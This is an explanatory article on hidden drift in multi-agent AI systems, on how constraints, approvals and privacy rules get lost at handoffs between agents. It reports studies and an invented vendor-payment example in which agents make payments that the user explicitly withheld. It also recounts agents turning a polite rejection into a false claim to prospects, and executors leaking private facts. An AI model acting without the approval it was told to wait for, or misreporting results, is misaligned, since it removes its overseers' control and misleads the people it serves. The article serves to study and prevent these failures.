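# Hidden drift in multi-agent AI systems: how small differences of interpretation compound

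## What multi-agent systems are and what drift means in them

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task by exchanging messages or acting on each other's results. Each agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads a goal, picks a tool (a web search, a code editor, a payment system), reads what the tool returns, and repeats the process until it stops. Drift is a failure in which the system's working understanding of the task, or its behaviour, moves away from what the user asked for because of what the agents pass to one another.

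### Agents, contexts and handoffs

The loop can run for a long time without human input. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a week of usage data from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in June 2026. Each user message set off 6.6 calls to the model on average, and the agent initiated 87% of all calls.

At each call, the model works from its context, the text it is given as input, which includes standing instructions, the user's message, its own earlier replies and the results of its tools. An instruction missing from the context has no effect on that call, however clearly the user wrote it earlier. Contexts are large, with a median of 68,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per call in the Copilot data, but they have a limit. When a long session nears that limit, Copilot has a model summarise the older material and continues from the summary. This happened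 in 7.8% of sessions, and the median summary cut the prompt by 73%.

A handoff is the point where one agent's output, such as a plan, brief, summary or file, becomes another agent's input. In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task and assigns the parts to other agents, the workers. (An orchestrator is also commonly called a "lead" or "supervisor", and a worker a "subagent".) Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a typical case, in which a lead agent reads the user's question, draws up a plan and starts several subagents, which search the web separately and send back their findings for the lead agent to combine.

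All a worker knows about its task is usually what the orchestrator wrote down for it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) presents a system that translates a branch of mathematical physics into computer-checkable proofs. A sub-agent in this system has no access to the orchestrator's conversation. It has only its instructions, some background notes and its files.

### Why developers split the work

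The most obvious reason to use several agents is that some tasks are too broad for one. When Anthropic's developers asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a single agent searching one company after another failed, but a group of agents that divided the list found the answers. Each subagent also starts with a fresh context, so it can read far more than the lead agent could hold and return only the relevant part. Specialisation is another reason, and it develops more gradually, as departments automate their own work and then find that the automated systems need to work together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personnel agent that processes a new hire and has to coordinate with an IT agent for access and a finance agent for payroll.

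Some of the advantage comes from using more computation. Anthropic reported that its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, and that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on a test of finding obscure facts online. Those figures come from 2025 models, but a newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), teams of coding agents scored higher than a single agent after two hours in all six comparisons, but the single agent reached about the same final score on average when it had twice the time.

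Splitting a task among agents can also do harm. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups under matched prompts, tools and computing budgets. The groups did 81% better on a financial analysis task but 70% worse on a planning task where each step depended on the last. The researchers attribute this partly to the fact that a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, while a group has to compress that history into messages, which lose information. Teams are useful because they condense information, but a condition can be lost when they do.

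The number of people who already work with agent teams depends on what counts as a team. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. Among OpenAI's own staff, 28.6% ran five or more, while about two thirds of outside users never ran two at once. But these agents might not count as teams, because one person runs them side by side and they may never read each other's output.

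Subagents are a closer match, and whether a user gets them can depend on the model. On questions about large codebases, *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 started at least one subagent in 96% of attempts and Sonnet 4.6 in 99%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a comparable tool, did so in about 1%. Groups of long-lived agents that interact as peers are rarer still. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) described true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy".

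### Four topologies

A multi-agent system's topology is the pattern of which agents read which other agents' output. Researchers mostly study four topologies, and real systems often combine them.

| Topology | Who reads what | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent reads the output of the one before it | Fixed sequences, such as draft, edit, check |
| Star, or a tree if workers have workers of their own | Workers read the orchestrator's briefs, and the orchestrator reads their reports | Research, programming |
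| Mesh | Agents read each other's outputs directly | Brainstorming, debate |
| Independent | No agent reads another's output; a fixed rule, such as a vote, merges the answers | Several separate attempts at one problem |

The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sorts systems into the types in the first three rows. The star appears to be a common choice in practice, since *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing inconsistent agent behaviour, counts orchestrator-led systems among the most widely used. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) tests the types in the last two rows with three agents each. In the independent version, the agents answer the same question and a mechanical rule merges their answers. In the mesh version, they answer, look at one another's work and answer again before a mechanical vote decides the result.

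A system's topology determines where a change in meaning can spread. In a chain, a changed word reaches every later agent. In a star, it has to pass through the orchestrator, which may catch it or send it to every worker at once. Independent agents exchange nothing, so they can't mislead each other, but nobody corrects them either. Kim and colleagues estimated that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrator-led groups 4.4 times. They attribute the difference to the orchestrator checking results before combining them. These figures cover errors in general, and a shift in meaning that looks reasonable might well get past the same checks.

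### An example: Friday's vendor payments

Suppose the finance manager of a small company writes to an agent system: "Prepare Friday's vendor payments. Send nothing before I approve." The first sentence sets a task. The second is a constraint, a condition that limits what the agents may do. (The company, the manager and the agents are invented.)

The orchestrator gives the first part of the job to a checker, an agent that compares invoices with purchase orders. Its brief reads, "Check the vendor invoices due Friday. Payment follows approval." This is a decent brief for the checker, which can't move money and so hardly needs to know who must approve the payments. But the brief drops the word "I" from the original instruction, so it no longer identifies that person.

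The checker finds that all fourteen invoices match their orders. It writes a note for the next agent: "Fourteen vendor invoices checked and approved for Friday." Accounts departments call an invoice "approved" once it has passed its check, and the checker's whole job was to pass or query invoices. But with this wording, an approval that someone else had yet to give has become one that the checker has already given.

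The payment worker has access to the bank account and a standing instruction to pay approved invoices on their due date. It reads the note, makes fourteen payments on Friday and reports, "Vendor payments complete, 14 of 14."

Every agent did something a reasonable colleague might defend, but the manager approved nothing and the money is gone. The report calls this an unauthorised action, because the agents did something for which the user had explicitly withheld permission.

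In this story, the constraint existed only as words. If the bank's software had required the manager's own confirmation, the checker's phrasing would have done no damage. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations, none of which let agents act with unrestricted autonomy. Many had built in similar stops, where a human must review or approve the work before the agents continue.

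### What counts as drift

The manager and the checker used the same word for two different things. This is an interpretive difference, a gap between two readings of the same instruction, fact or goal, where neither has to be an obvious error. ("Reading" here describes only how an agent's output treats the text and implies nothing about a mind.) Two agents can differ in the same way. Anthropic's lead agent sent out briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", which could reasonably refer to 2021 or 2025. One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

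A difference in interpretation may do no harm beyond some wasted searches if the lead agent notices it and sends out a better brief. It becomes drift when the system continues from the altered reading and so moves away from the request. Drift may build up gradually, or nearly all of it may occur at the first handoff, with later agents accurately copying a version that was already wrong. Which pattern is more common is an empirical question.

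The AI Village is a long-running project in which agents from different companies share a chat, documents and a common goal. Kozobarich recounts in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how the agents built a web tool to check whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent back a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents treated the reply as "social proof" that the tool was useful, and noted in memory that future messages should include it. By the end of the campaign they were telling other prospects that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. This is an observer's account of one extreme episode, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that drift can begin with a generous reading of an email and end in a false claim.

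Drift is easy to confuse with several other problems, including random error. If an agent copies an amount as 1,540 instead of 1,450, two other agents doing the same job separately will probably get it right and outvote it. Voting works because the errors are unrelated. Agents that read each other's output lose some of that protection. For example, ten payment workers that have all read the checker's note could all vote to pay. Kim and colleagues note that in long, interactive tasks, errors cascade through the steps and voting does not correct them.

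Machine-learning engineers also use the word "drift" in an older sense, to mean that an unchanged model becomes less accurate because its input data no longer resemble the data it learned from. This can happen when a fraud detector trained on last year's purchases is used after shopping habits have changed. The drift between the manager's request and the bank transfer was different, because nothing in the world had changed between the two.

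A single agent can also lose track of its goal during a long session. This is close to multi-agent drift, because an agent that continues from a summary of its own work is in much the same position as a worker reading someone else's brief. Agents in the AI Village regularly condense their memory files, and Kozobarich observes that after enough rounds the conclusions remain but the doubts attached to them are gone. Drift in a multi-agent system involves a similar loss, but it also involves at least one other agent, which has no memory of the original and may build on the summary.

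Drift does not need an attacker either. Reid and colleagues leave aside deliberate attempts to turn the system against its user, such as a forged invoice or an instruction hidden in a web page, and consider only agents that a single organisation controls and sets to work together. They still find six ways for the group to fail, which they summarise as "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." These failures include misinterpretation and lost information between agents.

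### Why drift stays hidden

The payment worker could not have compared the checker's note with the manager's message, because the message was never in its context. Keeping each agent's context short is much of the reason for splitting the work, but nothing technical prevents an orchestrator from quoting the user in every brief. GitHub's *How we made GitHub Copilot CLI more selective about delegation* recommends that a handoff state what the user asked, what the main agent already knows, what the subagent is responsible for and what kind of result it should return.

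Checks on single steps don't help much either, because each step makes sense given the one before it. On another occasion, the AI Village agents were brainstorming tasks they might give human helpers. One proposed an artwork visible from space, and another reduced this to a scavenger hunt. A hunt needs locations, locations seem to need data about them, and data seem to need a dashboard. Within five minutes the plan had grown to include time capsules around the world, environmental sensors and activation across 24 time zones, and it failed because it had become too big. A reviewer who checked whether each addition fitted the existing plan would have approved them all.

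A check of the final result would miss the skipped approval, because all fourteen payments went to the right vendors, for the right amounts, on the right day. The manager might have approved them all anyway, in which case she may never learn that nobody waited for her. The missing approval shows up only in the trace, the full record of messages and tool calls, and only to someone who compares the first message with the last. There are still good reasons to judge agents by the final result, since they reach correct answers by many routes. Anthropic recommends checking the end state when agents change stored data over many turns, with intermediate checkpoints for complex workflows.

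## How one handoff changes the force of an instruction

In the vendor-payment example, the manager's condition disappeared in two short texts, the orchestrator's brief and the checker's note. Whether a condition gets through a handoff depends on what the sender knows, what it writes down, and what the receiver can infer from that text.

### Sender, text and receiver

A sender can pass on only what it has understood. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to discover. An agent plays one life and writes a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent, which faces the same rules in a different layout. Each game had a complete statement of its rules that also fit into 300 characters, so Liu could grade every note fact by fact. A fresh agent with the full record of earlier play did as well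 as one that had played all along, so changing agents did not in itself hurt performance. The losses came from condensing the record into notes, and mostly from doing so repeatedly. Knowing the rules did not guarantee a good note either, since several of the designers' own notes stated every rule but, as originally worded, failed to get a model through the game.

A sender may also add details it has no basis for. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), orchestrators looked up simple facts, such as the release years of books, through executors that could search the web. One question concerned *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked its executor for the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The executor answered 2015, which is correct for the song. GPT-5 often added such details, and for older books they were mostly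 right. For books that came out after its training data ended, it named the correct medium (book, film or song) in only 4–6% of the cases where it named one. The executor could not detect these errors because it never saw the user's question.

Senders sometimes invent permissions and prohibitions too. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied summaries that two small models wrote for their own later use. Of these summaries, 1.2–2.4% contained restrictions with no basis in the record, and 0.1–1.3% contained baseless approvals.

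The receiver can repair some of this by investigating on its own. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through a bug fix and gave the half-finished files to successors. Some successors also got a log or notes from the first agent, which cut the median number of steps by 20–59% but had a smaller and less consistent effect on how many bugs they fixed. Successors with only the files could often reconstruct what had happened by rereading code and rerunning tests. That works for facts that leave traces in the files. The payment worker could have recalculated every total from the invoices, but it could not have learned from them that the manager wanted to approve the payments herself.

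Reports sent back to an orchestrator have similar gaps. In the experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, the orchestrator received only the executor's final answer. On items where a website had refused access during the search, single agents got 73% right, compared with 52–54% under delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, but an orchestrator learns of it only if the executor mentions it.

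### Still mentioned, no longer binding

A handoff can also mention a condition without keeping it binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes availability, meaning that the information is still in the text, from preservation, meaning that it still restricts what the next agent may do. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer finds that nobody may send a summary to a vendor until the security team has approved it. The handoff still contains the word "approval", so a search would find it, but it describes the approval as "a formality" that can follow later and shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

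Sun and colleagues call this kind of unresolved condition a blocker and describe it with four fields. The manager's request in the payment example has all four, but each is missing or changed in the checker's note.

| Field | What it settles | The manager's request | The checker's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Whether the action is blocked | Send nothing yet | No block |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Approval | Approval, apparently given |
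| Owner | Who can lift the block | The manager | Nobody named |
| Fallback | What agents may do meanwhile | Prepare the payments | Nothing stated |

(The example is not far-fetched. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether agent teams respect the limits of their authority, includes a task in which agents prepare vendor payments but may not issue them.)

In each episode, a reviewer agent with the full record identified the blocker. A separate call to the model then wrote a handoff under a particular condition, for example with a request to summarise or with a plan already under way. An executor saw the handoff, the goal and a list of possible actions, but not the underlying policy, and chose what to do. The main experiment consisted of 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. The reviewer found the blocker in every episode, so any loss happened after the review. When the handoff carried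 the four fields forward, the blocker was never lost and no executor chose a forbidden action.

The researchers scored the text and the action separately. They counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, or left out something the next agent needed to respect it. They found five ways this happens, and the table gives the most damaging version of each.

| Mechanism | What the sender does | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
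|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Summarises the finding over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral | Leaves the missing approval for someone downstream to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence | Repeats that the risk is low until the objection looks settled | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | Treats the blocker as an adjustment to a plan already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
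| Precedent substitution | Uses an earlier approval or exception in place of a current one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Milder versions, such as a handoff that put a deadline ahead of the blocker, deactivated about a third of the blockers. The compression figure comes from "multihop compression", in which one model call produced the whole series of summaries, so it doesn't show what several separate agents would do. In the payment example, the orchestrator's brief compressed the condition and the checker's note recast it.

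### Why damaged text and forbidden actions rank differently

Multihop compression damaged nearly every handoff, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. The deactivation rate describes only the handoff's text. An executor's actions also depend on which parts of the blocker remain and how it has been instructed to treat them. These executors were instructed to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats.

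The counts of lost fields suggest that keeping the fallback helps prevent forbidden actions. An executor that reads "request approval" has something useful and permitted to do, even if nothing tells it to stop. After multihop compression, 46% of the handoffs still contained the fallback. In Sun and colleagues' "restart state" condition, half the blockers lost their force but every handoff kept the fallback, and executors chose a forbidden action in only 1.4% of episodes. Ownership deferral can add a different problem, because the text may look like an authorisation while nobody in particular is responsible for checking it. This explanation is an inference from a few conditions, and the researchers did not report lost fallbacks separately for ownership deferral.

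A smaller test shows how far text and behaviour can come apart. A light summary deactivated 25% of the blockers and caused no forbidden actions at all. An ordinary handoff note deactivated all of them, and executors then did the forbidden thing 54.2% of the time. With heavier compression the figure rose to about 80%. Someone who checked only the actions would have seen nothing wrong with the light summaries, although a quarter of them had already lost the blocker. (The heaviest versions also added pressure to deliver, so brevity alone may not explain the rise.)

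### Repairing the text or warning the reader

To test whether the damaged text was causing the behaviour, Sun and colleagues ran executors on 64 damaged handoffs, with and without repairs. Without repairs, executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields restored, they recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs and never chose a forbidden action. The full repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action, which could have explained the result by itself. But a repair that left out the fallback, and so kept the old recommendation, also eliminated forbidden actions.

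Some fields matter more than others. In a related test with newly written handoffs, executors chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes without any repair. Restoring only the prerequisite, which is roughly "security approval is missing", lowered the rate only to 73.4%. Restoring only the stop label lowered it to zero, only the fallback to 10.9%, and only the owner to 21.9%. An executor apparently needs to be told that it must not act, or at least what to do instead, and a statement that an approval is missing doesn't convey that.

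The researchers also left the damaged text alone and instead prompted the executor to check for visible authorisation, which cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. This is nearly as good as repairing the text, and much easier, but 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged, so another agent that later reads the same file without the extra prompt gets the same misleading account. Repair is harder in practice because the researchers copied the missing fields from a source record they knew to be correct. A working system would need to keep such an original somewhere, for instance in a signed list of requirements passed along with the task.

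The averages hide large differences between models. Across all conditions, including the undamaged controls, the deactivation rate ranged from 16.2% for Qwen3.5-397B to 70.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning off. In a smaller follow-up, GPT-5.4 without reasoning deactivated 2.9% of blockers and chose no forbidden actions. With reasoning on, both rates were 17.6%. A figure like 76.7% therefore depends a good deal on which models were tested.

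### Facts outlast the rules on their use

Rules about who may learn a fact seem especially fragile. Suppose an employee tells a scheduling agent that she is seeing an immigration lawyer on Tuesday and that the coordinator shouldn't hear about the appointment. The next agent needs to know that she is busy on Tuesday. If the scheduling agent also passes on the reason but not her request, the next agent has no grounds for keeping the reason private.

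Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, built 36 scenarios of this kind from areas such as personnel, customer support and medical administration. Models wrote handoffs in several formats, and a judge model scored each fact and rule 1 if it survived intact, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent. The survival rate is the average of these scores.

| Model | Rules, free text | Rules, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
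|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The paper's abstract reports rule survival of about 0.80 in free text and 0.57 under the 25-word limit. These figures fit DeepSeek, but the other two models kept nearly all the rules in free text. The difference between rules and facts was much more consistent across models under the 25-word limit, where each model dropped between 25% and 39% of the rules entirely but none of the facts.

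"Rules" here also covers statements about where a claim came from and how certain it is. These survived least often under the 25-word limit. Remarks such as "Alex told me this privately" had a survival rate of 0.29 with GPT-5-mini and 0.08 with DeepSeek, and expressions of doubt such as "not confirmed" had rates of 0.48 and 0.38. Direct limits on the audience had rates above 0.80 with both models. Cutting a "probably" is ordinary editing, but it makes a guess read as a fact.

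Once a rule is gone, later agents rarely put it back. In a manual review of 40 handoffs written from material with no stated limits, only three added any protective language.

### Vague and explicit wording

A rule that survives the handoff may still fail if it is vague. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested this by writing handoffs that always included the private fact and varied only the wording of the rule. With no rule, GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 outputs. Adding "use discretion" reduced that only to 35. A polite request to consider not disclosing the particular fact reduced it to 6, and a plain statement that the fact was confidential to 2. The other two models showed the same sharp drop between the vague hint and the specific request. Polite wording did little harm as long as it made clear what the agent should withhold.

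They then replaced the sentence with an allowlist, a field attached to each fact that names the audiences allowed to receive it. With correct lists, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek and Qwen leaked in 0, 1 and 4 of 48 outputs. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the lists, the leaks rose to 44, 38 and 35, about as many as with no rule at all. Misspelling the field name led to 23, 18 and 14 leaks. The format evidently doesn't prevent leaks if its content is wrong. It also wasn't necessary, because an explicit sentence did about as well as a correct allowlist in the same comparison, with 0, 1 and 1 leaks.

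The correct lists also came from the researchers' answer key, so they are a best case. Agents did worse when they wrote their own handoffs, under six different instructions and formats, and GPT-5-mini leaked in 58 of 288 outputs. The two main models leaked two or three times in 48 with 5% of the allowlist labels wrong, and 11 and 15 times with 30% wrong.

In one control, contrary to most of this evidence, agents did better with a clear handoff than with none. The researchers gave a single agent the whole original conversation, including the explicit rule, with no handoff. GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 11, compared with only 2 and 1 when a handoff stated the rule clearly. So full access to the source did not ensure that the agent followed the rule. The handoff was unusually good, though, because the researchers had written it, and a larger model, which the paper doesn't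 name, leaked only once in 48 outputs when it had the whole conversation. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that splitting work among agents itself causes the problem. How the handoff states the rule seems to matter more.

### When the rule is present but the fact is missing

A rule can lose its effect even if every agent has a perfect copy of it. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, simulated a bank's checks on new customers and put the full policy manual into every agent's context. The information that makes a rule apply could still go missing, such as the discovery that a company has a hidden owner whom the bank must screen.

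The study compared a single agent with two ways of dividing the job. One was a pipeline, a chain of agents for intake, research and the decision. The other was an orchestrator with subagents that each had limited tools. The table shows how many of the facts that agents discovered later went missing, in tasks where a relevant fact had to cross two handoffs in the divided systems.

| Design | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 mini |
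|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Pipeline | 9 of 16 | 1 of 30 |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 22 of 26 | 1 of 18 |

The single agent's zeros follow from the definition, since it has no handoff at which to lose facts. The gap between the models is more informative. The orchestrator design lost 85% of the facts with Qwen, but one fact in 18 with GPT-4.1 mini. Its losses with Qwen were high although it found relevant facts more often than the single agent did, in 27 of 100 episodes against 16.

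Losing a fact in a handoff can make a system either more permissive or stricter. In one pair of tasks, the handoff omitted a hidden owner, so nobody screened that person. In the other, a customer had the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public office calls for extra checks, but a different birth date and nationality. When the handoff left out those differences, the agent making the decision escalated a harmless case. Qwen's orchestrator system lost the fact in 8 of 10 cases of the first kind and 14 of 16 of the second.

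These numbers are small, and the models did the job poorly overall, completing a case correctly and within policy in only 8 of 596 episodes. The experiment can therefore show that facts went missing, but not how much their loss would reduce a competent system's compliance.

By contrast, nearly all the facts in *Facts Without Rules* survived, but they were ones that the next agent obviously needed, such as whether a time slot was free. A difference in nationality looks like a minor detail unless the writer has the relevant rule in mind. Handoffs may lose whatever seems unnecessary for the immediate task, whether it is a rule or a fact that matters only because of a rule.

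### Why rules go first

That idea is close to the usual explanation, which is that summaries tend to keep whatever moves the task forward. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this explanation for the summaries that long-running agents write for themselves. These typically record the goal, progress and next steps, and an instruction such as "don't act until I tell you to" fits none of those categories. The explanation fits most of the results but remains a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied only how useful a rule looked for the task.

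They did test how much a user can help by changing how a constraint is stated. The summarisers kept only 17% of the constraints on average. With one summariser, calling the constraint important and saying that it applied to the whole session raised the rate from 9% to 24%. Repeating the constraint or placing it near the end also helped somewhat. By far the most effective remedy was to have a small, separate model read the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints, which preserved more than 90% of them.

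A related explanation, that models drop rules because they take them for background remarks rather than content, did worse in a direct test. Wang, Goyal and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed their label from "context" to "instructions". If the explanation were right, more rules should have survived, but the survival rate changed by at most about 0.07, sometimes up and sometimes down.

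Lack of space can't be the whole explanation either. The conversations in those scenarios averaged 29 words, and under the 25-word limit GPT-5-mini's handoffs were about half as long as the original, while DeepSeek's were closer to a third. On average, both models seem to have had room for more words. The one-sentence format may have led the models to leave out conditions, or perhaps a request for extreme brevity makes a model cut more than it has to.

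More capable models might solve part of the problem. GPT-4.1 mini lost far fewer facts than Qwen2.5-32B, and GPT-5.4 kept nearly all its blockers when its reasoning mode was off. But the larger unnamed model that did well with a full conversation kept rules at a rate of only 0.53 under the 25-word limit, slightly below the three smaller models. Most of the other models in these experiments were small or mid-sized, and none of the experiments on blockers, privacy rules and bank checks used a deployed system.

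Their tasks were also synthetic, with short records and clear right answers. Wang, Goyal and colleagues repeated the measurement on 493 agent records from PrivacyLens, an existing privacy dataset, to check whether their own scenarios had exaggerated the loss. Rule survival was 0.47 in free text and 0.28 in compressed text, while fact survival stayed at 0.95 or above. The models lost more of the rules on these records than in the researchers' own scenarios, though the records come from single agents and are partly synthetic themselves.

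## What repeated restatement does along a chain of agents

In a chain, most agents restate a text that is itself a restatement. Each restatement, in which an agent reads the previous message and writes the next, is called a hop. Small changes could grow from hop to hop, as people often expect. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) states this as a premise and compares it to chaos theory, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. A chain could also lose a little at every hop, lose a lot early and then nothing more, or settle on wording that the language model tends to produce whatever the original said. Three simple models make these possibilities precise enough to compare with experiments.

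### A constant loss at each hop

Suppose each hop loses the same share ε (epsilon) of the user's intent that has survived so far. After k hops, (1 − ε)^k remains and 1 − (1 − ε)^k has been lost. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply this formula to delegation from a user through an orchestrator and a specialist to a tool. With ε = 0.03, a chain of five agents loses 14.1% of the intent and a chain of ten loses 26.3%. They call this a conceptual model with declared parameters, so the 3% is illustrative, not measured.

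The same arithmetic appears in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), which models a single yes-or-no vote passed along an unreliable channel. If each step preserves a fraction γ of the signal, γ^L of it is left after L steps. This holds only when no new evidence enters along the way, so a chain can still be worth having if the agents in the middle look something up or check something.

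When loss compounds this way, each hop removes less than the one before, because less content remains. The first hop removes 3 percentage points and the tenth removes 2.3. Half the content is gone after about 23 hops. The formula assumes that all content is equally fragile, that every hop is equally lossy and that lost content never comes back.

### Loss with repair

If the agent at each hop loses an intact item with probability ε and restores a lost one with probability r, then a share p of intact items becomes (1 − ε)p + r(1 − p) after the hop. Over many hops, the share approaches r/(r + ε), where losses and repairs balance.

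With ε = 0.03 and r = 0.09, the share of intact items settles at 0.09/0.12, or 75%. At that level, each hop damages 3% of the intact items and repairs 9% of the damaged ones. Both amounts equal 2.25% of all items, so they cancel out.

| Hops | Intact, no repair | Intact, with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 88.2% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 82.0% |
| 20 | 54.4% | 76.9% |
| 50 | 21.8% | 75.0% |

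After five hops the two models differ by only about two points, so they are hard to distinguish using a short chain. After 50 hops one has lost most of the content, while the other stopped getting worse much earlier.

In the repair model, the endpoint doesn't depend on the starting message, so a chain that began with a completely garbled brief would also climb to 75%. Whether that could happen in practice depends on where the repairs come from.

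### What an agent can recover from the last message

Information theory sets a limit here, known as the data-processing inequality. Call the original request X, the message an agent receives Y, and the message it writes Z. If the agent knows nothing about X except through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing a message cannot add information about its source, so however long an agent reasons about the text, its output will contain no more information about the original request than the text did.

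In the vendor-payment example, the payment worker read that the invoices were "approved". It could have guessed from general knowledge that a finance manager probably wants to sign off on large payments, and it would have been right. But it would have made the same guess if the manager had written "pay these without asking me". Such guesses can make the final message more accurate on average because they are right in typical cases, but they carry no information about the particular request, so they don't help when the request is unusual.

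Some repairs are more than guesses. If a message gives fourteen amounts and a wrong total, the next agent can add them up, because the information is still there. An agent may also have another route to the original, such as the user's message in a shared file, and then the inequality doesn't apply to the last message alone. (A network with loops offers other routes too, though these may only bring an agent's own claim back to it.)

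The inequality also bears on whether to use several agents at all. *PACE* (2026) describes an argument by Tran and Kiela that, for a fixed number of reasoning tokens, agents passing reasoning to each other cannot get more information about the right answer than one agent using all the tokens. This assumes that the single agent keeps working well as its context grows. A group can do better when long contexts degrade the single agent, or when the task needs separate tools.

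A related result weakens the comparison with chaos. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) note in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* that when the same random restating process acts on two different sets of starting texts, the outputs become no easier to tell apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, can only shrink or stay the same. So each hop tends to erase the traces of where a message began. This doesn't limit the practical damage, because two briefs that differ by one word can still lead one agent to pay and another to wait.

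### A pull toward what the model expects

If agents fill gaps from what they already know, repeated restatement gives that knowledge more and more weight. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses an idealised case to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last.

Each learner starts with a prior p(h), the probability it assigns to each hypothesis h before seeing any evidence. It then sees data d from the previous learner and updates by Bayes' rule, so its new probability p(h|d) is proportional to p(d|h) × p(h). It picks one hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities and produces data for the next learner. Over many generations, the share of learners holding each hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

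An example with invented numbers shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that, before reading a brief, agents give an 80% probability to "approval" meaning the accounts check and 20% to it meaning the manager's own consent. Suppose also that each message points its reader to the intended meaning 90% of the time. If the manager means her own consent, 63% of chains still have that reading after one hop, 43% after two, 23% after five, and 20% in the long run. If she means the accounts check, 20% of chains end up with the other reading in the long run.

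This two-meaning case is a version of the repair model. At each hop, the chance of losing the manager's meaning is ε = 0.374 and the chance of returning to it is r = 0.094, so r/(r + ε) is 20%. The agents' expectations alone determine how often these "repairs" happen, as the data-processing inequality would suggest.

People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Iterated Learning* (Kalish and colleagues, 2007), participants learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers, and the chains converged on the relationships people find natural. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the chains settled on upward-sloping straight lines within one to four generations, whatever the starting data.

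The theorem's result can change when its assumptions do. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* explains that in many models of language transmission, weak learning biases become stronger along the chain, so the endpoint can exaggerate the learners' expectations. If learners also observe the world their messages describe, the endpoint can reflect the world as well as the prior. Language models only loosely match the theorem's idealised learners. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such chains to infer what models expect, but notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether models choose answers at random according to their probabilities, as the theorem requires, or settle on one deterministically.

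### Telephone games with older models

The most direct experiments are versions of the children's game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, all now several generations old. Each chain started from one of 20 human-written texts and gave every agent the same one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers ran each combination five times and measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step.

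They looked for attractors, values toward which texts move from many different starting points. For each property they fitted a straight line,

value after 50 steps = I + s × value at the start.

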